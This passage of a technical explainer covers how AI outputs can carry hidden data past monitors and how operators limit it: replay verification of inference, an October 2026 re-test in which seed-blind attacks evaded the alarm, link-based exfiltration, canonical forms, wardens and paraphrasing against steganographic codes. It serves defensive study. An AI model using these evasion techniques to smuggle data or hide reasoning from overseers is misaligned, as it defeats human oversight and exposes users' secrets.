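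The server's set-up can affect how many tokens match on replay more than the model does. Karvonen and colleagues replayed answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B on one type of chip. Practically every token matched if the server had used the same chip and software. The match rate fell to 97% for a server with an older chip and to 95% for one with different software. A server that used the wrong seed still matched on 85% of tokens, because at most points in a text only one token is at all likely.

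### Scoring a mismatch

Since some honest tokens will mismatch, the monitor needs to judge how bad each mismatch is. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a score called Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), which is the winner's total minus the sent token's total, both computed on the trusted machine. It is zero if the two are the same token. In the example, a server that sent A would score 0.007, which rounding could easily explain, while one that sent C would score 2.4.

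The score is also useful for finding faults unrelated to spying. In tests, it needed about 300 tokens to reliably detect a model with weights compressed to 4 bits each. Karvonen and colleagues point to a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone found it. An operator who would never adopt the check to guard against hidden messages may want it to catch faults like these.

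Rinberg and colleagues convert the gap into the likelihood that rounding errors would have caused the sent token to be chosen, and accept the token if that likelihood is above a threshold. The operator sets the threshold by running honest traffic through the monitor and deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. With the settings that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues later used, a token passes if its gap is below about 3.5, so even C would pass.

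### How much the tolerance can leak

Let Aₜ be the set of tokens that the monitor would accept at position t. A sender who wants to avoid an alarm has to choose from this set, so the choice conveys at most log₂ |Aₜ| bits, where |Aₜ| is the number of tokens in the set. As with several exempt fields in one message, the bits add up, so a response of n tokens carries at most

log₂ |A₁| + log₂ |A₂| + … + log₂ |Aₙ| bits.

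A position with only one acceptable token adds nothing, since log₂ 1 = 0. As a rough model of their data, Rinberg and colleagues take 2% of positions to be open to two tokens and the rest to one. The average is then

0.98 × log₂ 1 + 0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token.

A 500-token response has ten open positions, which allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 acceptable versions and so can carry 10 bits. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key takes 26 responses.

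The sum holds for every method of attack, as any count of accepted outputs does, but the 2% comes from honest responses. The sender's choice of token at an open position changes the text that follows, so a sender could look ahead and steer towards passages with more open positions.

Theorem 5.3 of the paper limits how much a sender can gain from this kind of search. If a share p of positions is open to q tokens each, a sender who can try only a limited number of continuations will almost never find a response with noticeably more open positions than usual, so the leak stays close to p log₂ q bits per token. With p = 0.02 and q = 2, this again gives about 0.02. The proof requires a long seed that the receiver doesn't know, and noise that depends on the tokens chosen so far, so that the sender can't work it all out in advance. It also assumes that open positions are independent of each other,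 and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts for which this is false.

### Results on four models

The experiments used 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and each model wrote up to 500 tokens per prompt. Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama and two were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. For many thresholds, the team counted the tokens the monitor would accept at each position and added up the logarithms of those counts. This gave the maximum leak at each threshold without anyone having to act as the attacker. The team also calculated each threshold's false-positive rate.

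With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models, the tolerance left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data, which slows an intruder more than 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the results only slightly worse.

The 0.5% is a share of the about 16 bits per token that a server could send if nobody checked it and it chose freely from the whole vocabulary. So it amounts to 0.08 bits per token, four times the rough estimate of 0.02. The difference is plausible because some positions accept more than two tokens and the total includes an allowance for tokens that fail the score.

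A factor of 200 probably overstates what the check adds in practice. A server that sent 16 bits per token would be writing gibberish, and customers would quickly complain. A sender who keeps the text natural can send at most the entropy of the text, which Karvonen and colleagues measured at about 0.4 bits per token for the same model on other prompts. For that sender, a limit of 0.08 bits per token is a fivefold reduction. The reduction could be larger, since 0.08 is the most that could leak and no one has shown an attack that achieves it.

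The limit also depends on who writes the prompts. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) reran the check on six models and found slowdowns of 146 to 254 times on ordinary prompts, but only 60 to 118 times when the attacker chose the prompts.

### Problems in the published figures

The latest version of the paper still has an ambiguity and two weak theorems that operators should know about before relying on it.

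The paper's false-positive rate is ambiguous. It is below 10⁻² (1% of tokens) in the abstract and 10⁻² percent (0.01%) in the list of contributions. In 500-token responses, a rate of 1% gives five false flags per response, while 0.01% gives one in every 20 responses. The lower figure is probably right, because the paper's plots show the rate in percent.

Theorem 5.1 covers a sender and receiver who both know the seed, and a monitor that rejects a response of ℓ tokens if its probability is below 2^(−ℓτ), where τ is a threshold in bits per token. One half of the theorem limits the sender to τ bits per token. This half is sound because probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) responses can pass.

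The other half is a bound on the false-positive rate. There are V^ℓ possible responses, where V is the size of the vocabulary, and each rejected one has a probability below 2^(−ℓτ), so the rate is at most

V^ℓ × 2^(−ℓτ) = 2^(ℓ(log₂ V − τ)).

The bound on the false-alarm rate is below 1, and therefore informative, only if τ is greater than log₂ V, or about 16 bits. But at a threshold that high, the leakage limit is useless because it allows the sender to use the entire vocabulary. The theorem therefore can't show that a threshold keeps both leaks and false alarms low, and the only evidence for that comes from the experiments.

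Theorem 5.2 covers the strictest design, in which the server receives the noise for each token only after committing to the previous one. This ought to give the smallest leak of all. The formula is

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(q − 1),

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. With p = 0.02 and q = 2 it gives 1 − 0.14 − 0 = 0.86 bits per token, 43 times the figure from Theorem 5.3, which has looser conditions.

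The cause seems to be a wrong error probability. The formula takes the probability that the channel delivers the wrong symbol, and the theorem sets this to 98%, the share of positions where the sender has no choice. But a two-symbol channel that is wrong 98% of the time is almost perfect, because the receiver can reverse every symbol. Where the sender has no choice, the token will still be the desired one about half the time by chance, so the error probability should be about 49%. The formula then gives 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits per token. Few operators will build a system this strict, and for the others the theoretical estimate is still 0.02 and the measured one 0.08.

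### The "suspicious" tier

The likelihood score has a flaw that led to a second exemption. About 0.1% of the honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B received the worst possible score, the same as thousands of tokens that were never candidates. One likely reason is that servers discard improbable tokens before sampling, and rounding can put a token just inside the cut-off on one machine and just outside it on the other. In several honest set-ups, Karvonen and colleagues found that 0.11% of this model's tokens fell outside the trusted machine's cut-off, close to the share that received the worst score.

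Changing the threshold doesn't help. To accept these tokens, the monitor would have to accept almost any token at every position. If it flags them, about 39% of honest 500-token responses will contain at least one false alarm. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a test of how highly the model ranks the token by its logit, before the noise. Most honest tokens are among the model's top 16 or so. A token that fails the score but ranks highly is now only "suspicious", and the monitor reserves "dangerous" for tokens that fail both tests:

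| Tier | Likelihood score | Rank by logit | Bits counted at that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Passes | Any | log₂ of the number of accepted tokens |
| Suspicious | Fails | Within the cut-off R | log₂ R |
| Dangerous | Fails | Beyond the cut-off R | log₂ V, about 16 |

The main result uses a cut-off of R = 8, so a suspicious token counts as 3 bits. The false-positive rate includes only honest tokens in the dangerous tier, but up to 0.5% of honest tokens could also be suspicious, which is two or three in a 500-token response.

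This tier's safety depends on what the operator does with suspicious tokens. Rinberg and colleagues suggest logging them, looking for patterns across customers and machines, and slowing down any that produce too many. If the operator ignores them, the sender can use any of the top eight tokens at every position. The channel then carries at least 3 bits per token, almost 40 times the measured limit of 0.08.

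An operator who caps suspicious tokens at 0.5% should still recalculate the leak, because the paper's formula leaves out part of it. The formula adds 3 bits for each suspicious token, an average of 0.015 bits per output token. But a sender can also encode information in the positions of the suspicious tokens, which a receiver with the seed can identify. These positions can carry another h(0.005) = 0.045 bits per output token, bringing the total to about 0.06 bits, four times the formula's result.

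### The October 2026 re-test

In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues reported what happens if a monitor raises an alarm only for dangerous tokens. They simulated two classes of attack, which differ in whether the compromised server has access to the noise. One of the researchers, Keri Warr of Anthropic, had also worked on the original design.

A seed-blind sender sees the model's logits but not the noise, so it can't tell which token the trusted machine will produce. It hides its message by choosing among tokens with almost equal logits. A seed-aware sender can calculate the trusted machine's token and chooses a different one only when the two are nearly tied, where honest mismatches also occur. The team ran both attacks on the four models in the table of honest mismatch rates, with 250 test prompts each. From the responses, they drew 1,000 random streams of 250 for every attack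 setting, and as many honest streams for comparison. An alarm went off at the first dangerous token in a stream.

| Attack | Attack streams that set off the alarm | Honest streams that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-blind | 0% on every model | 100% on every model |
| Seed-aware | 63.1% to 100% | 98.4% to 100% |

The alarm caught none of the seed-blind streams, although they could carry an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. A seed-blind sender always picks tokens that the model ranks near the top, so they pass the rank test and any mismatches count as suspicious at worst. An honest server occasionally draws a low-ranked token because that token received a lot of noise. If rounding then changes the outcome on the trusted machine, the token fails both tests and counts as dangerous.

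Both seed-aware senders and honest servers set off the alarm, so it is useless for telling them apart. On Llama-3.2-3B, the most cautious version of the attack triggered it in 63.1% of streams, compared with 98.4% for honest traffic. Drawing responses at random would produce about these percentages if one of the 250 attack responses and four of the honest ones contained a dangerous token. Four in roughly 52,000 honest tokens is a little under 0.01%, which is consistent with the lower of the two published false-positive rates.

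The false alarms reflect the alarm rule more than the original design. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine the scores of many tokens, because a defender can't know in advance how an attacker will spread a message over customers and machines. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues needed a rule for their comparison and chose to stop at the first dangerous token. Such a rule will eventually fire on honest traffic. Their honest test sets contained 52,000 to 112,000 tokens per model, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce five to eleven false flags.

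A rule that waited for more evidence before raising an alarm would reduce the false alarms, but it would still miss the seed-blind attack if it counted only dangerous tokens, because the attack produced none. The attack's mismatches were all in the tier that the designers had created to avoid false alarms. A sequential test caught every seed-blind stream by pooling these mismatches over many responses.

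In both simulated attacks, the receiver also needs to see the model's probabilities for the leading tokens to work out which choices the sender had. Some commercial services don't give customers these probabilities. Withholding them would stop the decoders in the re-test, but a sender could still use a slower code that the receiver can read from the text alone.

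## Narrowing an exemption so that it leaves less choice

Seeded replay leaks little because the trusted machine can recompute nearly every token. Most exemptions are much looser. For instance, the commit rule accepts any text in the right format, although the operator already has the information needed for a stricter rule.

### From 160 bits to zero

The operator can have the monitor look up each identifier in the team's repository and accept only those that exist. If the repository holds 50,000 commits, the choice among them carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. The monitor can also get the reported commit's identifier from the Git server and accept only that one. The agent then has no choice of identifier.

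| What the monitor accepts | Accepted identifiers | Bits per report | Reports needed for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any string of the right shape | 2¹⁶⁰ | 160 | 2 |
| Any commit in the repository | 50,000 | 15.6 | 17 |
| Any of the agent's 20 commits that day | 20 | 4.3 | 60 |
| The commit that the report is about | 1 | 0 | No number is enough |

The table lists the options from least to most preferred. If the monitor can compute the expected value itself, the operator should accept only that value. Otherwise, the operator should accept only values on a known list, or any value with the right shape if there is no usable list.

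A monitor can supply many values itself, as the customer does with the price in Lampson's purchase order. The status report with a commit identifier, a UUID, a date and a list of ten changed files could carry about 319 bits. The monitor can look up the identifier, fill in today's date, and copy the file names from the commit in alphabetical order. It can't predict the agent's UUID, which is random, but it can generate one itself. None of the four fields then carries information from the agent. Inserting the values instead of comparing them with the agent's also prevents false alarms over mismatches.

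A list brings back some of the false alarms that the looser rule prevented, because honest reports sometimes mention a commit in an outside library or one that a colleague has since deleted. But extending the list adds little capacity. Adding a library with another 50,000 commits doubles the list, which raises the capacity by only one bit, from 15.6 to 16.6.

The zero in the table is correct only if the agent can't influence the value, and in this example it can. Git computes the identifier from the commit's contents, which the agent writes. Changing a word in the description produces a new identifier, so the agent can keep editing until the first few characters are the ones it wants. Choosing k bits this way takes about 2ᵏ attempts. Twenty bits take about a million attempts, which a computer can make in seconds, while 80 bits are out of reach for almost anyone. So the agent can send 20 bits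 or more per report even under the strictest rule.

The operator can close this gap by having the server complete each commit with a random value that the agent can't predict. Each further attempt then requires another real commit, which the monitor can count. Alternatively, the report can use a server-assigned serial number.

### OpenAI's rule for links

An agent that opens a web link sends the full address to the website, whose owner can log it. Someone who has planted instructions on a page can therefore try to make the agent request an address with private data at the end. If the agent can fill 200 characters with any of 64 symbols (letters, digits, hyphens and underscores), each character carries 6 bits and one request carries 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits.

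OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't a sufficient defence. First, many legitimate sites have redirects, which forward a visitor to another address, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at the attacker's. Second, a strict list causes false alarms because people visit far more sites than it can cover, and frequent warnings teach users to click through without thinking.

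OpenAI checks the exact address instead. Its crawler explores the public web, without access to users' conversations or accounts, and records the addresses it finds in an index. An agent may load an address automatically if it is already in the index. An address that an agent has just made up to carry someone's data is very unlikely to be there. If an address isn't in the index, the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning and decides whether to load it.

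The check, called Safe Url, also covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches by its Deep Research tool, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). OpenAI does not report in either post what share of honest links fail the check. An operator copying the design should measure this early, since each failure interrupts the agent or the user.

Like a list of commits, the index has to be independent of the agent, because an agent that can add entries can write its message into them. Anthropic uses a different list for its Claude models. According to its *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or in search results. Willison (2026) reports that this list used to include links on fetched pages, which let a hostile page extend it, and that Anthropic has since excluded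 them.

### What a choice of 36 addresses can carry

Exact matching prevents the agent from writing data into an address, but the agent can still choose which of the known addresses to open. An attacker can publish some pages, wait for the crawler to record them, and assign each one a meaning. *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, OpenAI's technical paper on the safeguard, discusses this. The simplest version uses one page for each letter and digit, as a security researcher describes in a review of the paper, Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

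With 36 pages to choose from, each fetch carries log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits, compared with 1,200 bits for an address the agent can write freely. A 256-bit key takes 50 fetches, which an operator might notice, but a six-digit login code takes only six at one digit per fetch.

The amount of data each fetch can carry depends on how many accepted addresses the receiver can observe. If the index held ten billion addresses, someone who saw every request could receive 33 bits per fetch, but a website's owner sees only requests for that site's pages. A larger site lets the attacker receive more bits per fetch. Embrace The Red points out that the code could use thousands of pages, and 4,096 pages would carry 12 bits per fetch.

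One proposed remedy is to forbid the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. The agent then has 36 options for its first fetch, 35 for the second, and so on. If it fetches all the pages, it can do so in 36! different orders, which carry

log₂ 36! ≈ 138 bits

in total, a little over half the key. The option of stopping early adds only about 1.4 bits. If the requests also arrived in a scrambled order, the receiver would learn only which pages the agent had opened. That would reduce the total to 36 bits, one for each page.

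Caching has a similar effect to a ban on repeat requests, but still lets an agent reread a page for a good reason. The system keeps a copy of each page it fetches and uses the copy if the agent asks again, so the repeat request never reaches the website. Embrace The Red suggests that keeping copies for a few minutes would probably be enough. But an agent that can wait for a copy to expire can request the page from the website again, so copies should last at least as long as the session. Anthropic's tool also caches pages, but mainly for speed, and according to its documentation the caching behaviour may change.

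Neither remedy helps much with a larger site. With 4,096 pages, sending the key takes 22 fetches with or without a ban on repeats, and the ban removes less than 0.1 bit from the total. A cap on the number of fetches is more dependable. Five fetches carry at most about 26 bits with 36 pages and 60 bits with 4,096. Anthropic lets developers set such a cap for each request, but there is no default cap, and an agent can send more across several requests unless the operator also keeps a running total.

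A cache can close the channel completely if the system fills it in advance and never contacts the website during a conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting in which browsing uses only stored pages and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The website's owner sees none of the browsing, however many pages the site has.

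Users of this setting have to accept missing or outdated search results, and they lose Deep Research and agent mode altogether. Even then, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that data may still leave through connected apps, and the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The trade-off is reasonable for an executive handling confidential papers, but few people would want the setting for everyday research.

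### Canonical forms

Even a short list can leave a lot of choice if the monitor ignores differences that the receiver can see. The commit rule allowed 18 more bits of choice because it ignored capitalization. Ignoring capitals was reasonable, since they don't change which commit the identifier refers to, but passing them on to the receiver was a mistake.

A canonical form is the single fixed way of writing something that has several equivalent forms. The monitor converts each output to its canonical form and delivers the converted version. If it converted only a copy for inspection and delivered the original, the receiver could still read the differences. The table gives some examples of what the conversion removes:

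| Free choice | Most bits it can carry | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in a commit identifier | 18 | Small letters |
| Order of eight named fields | 15.3 | Alphabetical order |
| Three names for the same tool | 1.6 | One approved name |
| One or two spaces at each of 50 gaps | 50 | One space |
| Invisible characters between letters | No limit unless the length has one | None |

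Metere's monitor strips invisible characters, replaces letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, and puts named fields in a fixed order. In tests with working encoders, this reduced the measured capacity of five hiding methods based on such variations to zero. These changes should not affect what a reader sees, so the monitor makes them from the first day. Steps that could damage legitimate text begin in a trial mode, where the monitor only records the changes it would have made.

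The trial mode left four channels completely open: the number of spaces, repeated punctuation, the choice of synonyms, and blocks of encoded text. The monitor logged every attempt to use them but blocked none. The result for spaces is surprising because Metere says the first step already normalises whitespace. With every step switched on, the measured capacity of all four channels was zero. Operators of such a system should test the settings they use, because the defaults may protect much less than the full set of steps.

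Some of the supposedly harmless conversions are harmless only in certain languages. Removing invisible characters would damage Persian text, which uses one to separate parts of a word, and some emoji, which need another to display correctly. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would corrupt a message in Russian. A team that writes only English reports can apply these conversions everywhere, but other teams will have to exempt certain languages and count what those exemptions let through.

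Fixed rules can standardize wording as well as spelling. Metere's monitor can replace listed synonyms with one standard word, and consistently use either "don't" or "do not" and either active or passive sentences. These rules closed all four word-choice channels in a separate test with 40 trials each. A sender can still use any variation that the rules don't cover, which is the main reason to consider having a language model rewrite the text instead.

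A form is better than free text where one can be used. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* gives the example of a planning assistant that must report a tool, a priority and a decision. If the three fields can come in any order and the tool has two accepted names, there are 3! × 2 = 12 ways to write the same report, and the choice among them can carry about 3.6 bits. Fixing the order and accepting only one name removes that capacity.

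*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* also compares several defences by how much better a decoder could guess a hidden value with the messages than without them. The decoder's advantage was 31.5 percentage points with unrestricted messages, 18.1 when the system only cleaned up the text, and zero with a fixed set of fields. Agents using the fixed fields completed 83% of tasks exactly as required, compared with 62.5% for agents using unrestricted messages. Logging without blocking gave the same results as no defence. These tests used small open models and a limited set of decoders, but they are a good sign that a strict format needn't make agents less useful.

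The conversion has to be the last change made to a message. Companies often reformat, translate or redact text before sending it, and doing so after the conversion can put back variations that it removed. If people edit reports by hand, their edits should go through the monitor too.

### Active wardens

Network engineers worked on the same problem two decades ago and borrowed their terms from the prisoners' story. A passive warden reads the traffic and reports anything suspicious, while an active warden changes the traffic as it passes. By changing everything, an active warden can destroy a hidden message without detecting it. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was developing active wardens, argued that substantial damage may already have occurred by the time a detector reacts.

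In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) built an active warden as part of a firewall. To decide how much a warden may change the traffic, they introduced minimal requisite fidelity, a level of accuracy that is good enough for honest users but too low for a hidden message to survive.

How well this works depends on the type of data. Pictures have no exact specification, so a warden can add noise to them, but only as much as viewers will accept. Metere's rounding of colour values has the same limit. Random noise would break internet packets, which have a specification, but that specification also defines which parts have no effect on honest traffic. For example, if a packet contains padding that no program reads, the warden can set it to zero, which removes all the hidden data without changing the packet's meaning. Fisk and colleagues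 could therefore say with high confidence that a warden can eliminate certain channels completely.

Some fields do affect honest traffic, so the warden has to compromise when changing them. Every internet packet contains an 8-bit counter that each router on the way reduces by one. A router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero, so that lost packets don't circulate forever. The sender chooses the starting value and can use it to signal up to 8 bits. A warden can remove this choice by resetting the counter to a fixed value, but a value that is too low will stop some packets from reaching their destination, and one that is too high will let lost packets waste more capacity.

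A warden with information about the network can replace a range of acceptable values with the correct one. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes network-aware wardens that use a map of the network and a record of earlier packets. A monitor that can consult the repository can narrow the range in the same way.

An AI system's tool calls and status reports are more like packets, and its free prose is more like a picture. An operator can say exactly which changes to a tool call preserve its effect, but nobody has a complete list of the changes that preserve a paragraph's meaning.

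### Exemption by signature

When the monitor can neither determine the right content nor convert it safely, it can check who produced it. Metere's monitor, for example, does not degrade signed images and sound.

The signature covers one file. The producer, such as a program that draws charts, attaches a statement with the file's content type and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It signs the statement with a private key, and the monitor checks the signature with the matching public key. The monitor sets its lists of trusted keys and exempt content types at start-up, and the agent can't add to them later. Even if the signature is genuine, the exemption doesn't apply if the file has changed or its type isn't on the list. Without a list of trusted keys, the monitor degrades everything, so an incomplete installation causes poor picture quality instead of a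 leak.

This membership rule lists trusted producers instead of outputs, and it does not limit what those producers can send. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the lowest binary digits of the three colour values in each pixel can together hold three million bits, enough for more than 11,000 256-bit cryptographic keys. The security of the exemption then depends on who can get a file signed.

Metere limits this risk by keeping the private key in a separate process, which signs files for the producer but doesn't let it read the key. Each key lasts until the producer restarts, and the system records which person or program started the job. An intruder who takes over a producer can't read the key, but can have any file signed until the restart. This exposure is limited if the program restarts every hour, but a program that runs for months needs a different safeguard, such as scheduled restarts.

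A signed output can also carry a hidden message when the program that produced it works perfectly. Suppose an agent gives a trusted program the numbers for a bar chart. With 20 bars and 100 distinguishable heights, the chart can carry 20 × log₂ 100 ≈ 133 bits, and the program will correctly sign it as a chart. A speech program that reads out the agent's text has the same weakness. The operator should have the program take its numbers directly from the source data, or check the agent's request as strictly as any other output. Degrading signed images slightly also makes sense if nobody needs their full quality.

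### When several answers are right

Suppose an agent scheduling a meeting finds 16 times when everyone is free. All 16 are correct, so checking correctness can't distinguish an honest choice from a coded one, and the choice can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Canonical forms don't help, because the times are different answers, not different ways of writing the same answer. In general, M equally valid answers can carry log₂ M bits if the agent is free to choose among them. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* states this as a theorem.

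Tasks differ greatly in how much of this freedom they leave. In tests with small open models, the decoder's advantage was about 35 percentage points for planning and negotiation, 13 for tool use and only 2 for summarization. The low figure for summaries is surprising, since there are many ways to summarize a text. It probably depends on which signals the test looked for, so it isn't evidence that summaries are safe.

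A fixed rule, such as always requiring the earliest free time, removes the agent's choice if the monitor can read the calendars and work out the 16 options itself. If the monitor relies on the agent's list, the agent can leave out the earlier times so that its preferred one comes first. A fixed rule can also have unwelcome effects. For example, if code reviews always go to the first available person in alphabetical order, the same few people will do most of them.

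The rule must also not depend on anything the agent can adjust. The order of images in a batch can carry a message, and four images have 4! = 24 possible orders, or 4.6 bits. Metere's monitor sorts unsigned images by hash and counts the remaining capacity as zero, unless an attacker can find a second file with the same hash. But the agent can control the order without finding such a file, by making small changes to the images until their hashes sort the way it wants. For four images, this takes about 24 attempts. The monitor can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the hashes, or simply by shuffling the images.

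Random selection works for other tasks too. The monitor numbers the valid options and draws one, so the agent has no influence on which meeting time or reviewer comes up. If outsiders need to verify that the draw was fair, the monitor can use a public source of unpredictable numbers that anyone can check. It must fix the list of options before the number appears, or an agent that helps write the list could arrange it to get the option it wants. The agent also must not be able to request another draw, because with 16 options it would get the one it wanted after 16 draws on average.

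Proving that an agent followed such rules can be slow. The system in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* can attach a cryptographic proof that a message follows from the permitted information and the public random number. With a proof for every message, the median delay was 27.5 seconds. When the system proved only about one message in six, the delay for messages without proofs fell to a third of a millisecond, because checking a message is much faster than proving it. A monitor that makes the draw itself doesn't need the agent to prove anything, so most operators can avoid this delay.

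Tie-breaking works only if the monitor can list the valid options. It can do this for calendars and reviewers, and often for tool calls, but not for a long plan or an explanation in prose. If it can't, the operator has to estimate how many bits the choice could carry and count them towards a limit for that destination.

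## Rewriting outputs: what paraphrasing removes and what it leaves

A monitor can pass an agent's output through a paraphraser, a model that rewrites it in other words before delivery. This is possible even when the monitor can't list every good output, as with explanations of a software bug, and so can't prescribe one or draw one at random. Unlike the fixed rules that produce a canonical form, a paraphraser needs no list of the variations to remove.

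### Wording and meaning

Suppose an agent and a receiver have agreed that "large" stands for 0 and "big" for 1. Ten such word choices carry 10 bits. A paraphraser then rewrites each sentence, perhaps with "sizeable" or with no adjective. If its word choices don't depend on the agent's, the receiver learns nothing from them.

Suppose Tuesday and Wednesday both suit everyone for a software release, and the agent recommends Tuesday to send a 0 or Wednesday to send a 1. The paraphraser can reword the recommendation, but it has to keep the day because the day is part of the meaning, so the bit gets through.

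Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, turn this into a theorem. They treat writing as two steps, in which a model first picks a meaning and then picks a wording for it. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and draws a fresh wording. Whatever the receiver learns about the original text X from the delivered text Y must then come through the meaning M, so

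I(X; Y) ≤ H(M),

where I is the mutual information and H the entropy.

For example, an agent that reviews code might have four possible verdicts and 32 ways to word each. It can send 4 × 32 = 128 different texts, so each text can carry up to 7 bits. Ideal paraphrasing leaves only the verdict, which carries at most 2 bits.

The theorem uses the entropy of the meanings the model would normally produce, which is below 2 bits if honest agents favour one verdict. As with any exemption, that lower figure holds only if the sender chooses each meaning as often as honest agents do. The safe figure for an operator is therefore the logarithm of the number of possible meanings.

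Motwani and colleagues expect real senders to fall short of the limit, partly because a text's meaning can be ambiguous. "She has wings" may describe a bird or be a metaphor. But a real paraphraser's wording, unlike an ideal one's, depends partly on the original wording, which lets through some information that the theorem doesn't count.

A paraphraser could also change the meaning, but it would need a way to identify which changes are harmless. If an agent lists the steps it took, their order may be a signal or just the order in which things happened. A paraphraser that didn't see the events can't determine which, and if it reorders the steps, other agents may act on a false account.

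### The first measurements, in 2023

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measures how much hidden information remains after paraphrasing. Roger and Greenblatt were concerned that a model could hide steps of its reasoning in its choice of words. They had programs and language models hide random bits in answers, had a second model rewrite the answers, and checked whether a decoder could still recover the bits.

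The tests covered six schemes for hiding a message. Two adjusted the probabilities of words, as watermarks do. Three others put the message into invented acronyms, an age that the model gave for itself, or the opening sentence. In the last, the model devised a scheme for the occasion. In most of the tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5 paraphrased them. The paraphraser has to be weak enough that it can't read a hidden message and pass it on.

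To estimate capacity, they counted how often a whole message survived. If an n-bit message arrives intact with probability f and is otherwise scrambled, the capacity is

C = n − h(f) − (1 − f) log₂(2ⁿ − 1),

where h(f) is again the entropy of a biased coin. A 30-bit message that survives 5% of the time therefore carries about 1.2 bits per answer.

Some schemes hid many bits per answer before paraphrasing. Afterwards, nearly all of them carried fewer than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the acronyms and the improvised schemes carried more than 1 bit after paraphrasing, and they also lowered answer quality the most.

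How much paraphrasing harmed honest answers depended on the task. The score was how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. Paraphrasing barely changed this score on AQUA-RAT, a set of mathematics problems, but lowered it by 8% on AlpacaEval, a mixed set of everyday requests. The AQUA-RAT score reflected only how good the reasoning looked, not whether the final answer was correct.

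Even at two bits per answer, an agent that sends a thousand answers a day could leak up to 2,000 bits daily, or nearly eight 256-bit keys. The tests also didn't cover senders who search for phrasings that a particular paraphraser tends to leave unchanged. Roger and Greenblatt assumed that the defender would train the paraphraser after seeing the sender's model, and so could correct such habits. An operator who never updates the paraphraser can't make those corrections.

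Even a paraphraser as perceptive as the receiver would let some hidden messages through. If each independently notices an n-bit message with probability q, the average leak is about nq(1 − q) bits per answer, because the message gets through only when the receiver notices it and the paraphraser doesn't. For a 30-bit message and q = 10%, this is 2.7 bits. Roger and Greenblatt also tried penalising answers that another model flagged as suspicious. The acronym scheme still got about 2 bits through when the sender ran the same check on its own answers and replaced those that failed.

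### Six codes and two paraphrasers

By 2026 researchers were testing codes that used a text's meaning as well as its wording. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise loan applications and hide one bit in each summary (whether the applicant was English or Welsh). In a separate run, the same model read the summary and accepted or rejected the loan. The right decision in this artificial data depended only on nationality, so the share of correct decisions showed how well the bit had survived.

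Two paraphrasers rewrote 1,000 summaries for each code. The mild one had instructions to keep every detail and the structure of the text. The aggressive one had instructions to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the meaning. Without paraphrasing, the decoder was right every time for all six codes.

| What carried the bit | Correct after mild paraphrasing | Correct after aggressive paraphrasing |
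|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or small letters | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| A neutral summary, or a sceptical one that invents missing information | 100% | 95% |
| A favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Guessing gives 50%. The mild paraphraser removed only the code based on active and passive sentences. It left the headings unchanged because it was instructed to keep the structure. A fixed rule that puts all headings in the same style would have removed the code in them with almost no drawback, so it makes sense to apply fixed rules as well and use the paraphraser only for what they can't handle.

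The aggressive paraphraser weakened all four codes based on form, but the table doesn't prove that it destroyed them. The 38% for "employment" or "job" is well below 50%, which suggests that the paraphraser often swapped one word for the other. If so, a receiver who knew this could reverse each reading and be right 62% of the time. The decoder was also trained only on unparaphrased summaries, and one trained on paraphrased summaries might do better. On the other hand, the 74% for lists may be partly due to the applicants' finances, which alone can predict about 70% of the decisions.

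Neither paraphraser had much effect on the two codes based on meaning, as the theorem predicts. A monitor with access to the loan application could catch the invented gaps, because they are false. It would have more trouble with the last code, because an applicant's degree can be a sign of earning power or of being overqualified for the job, and both readings are defensible.

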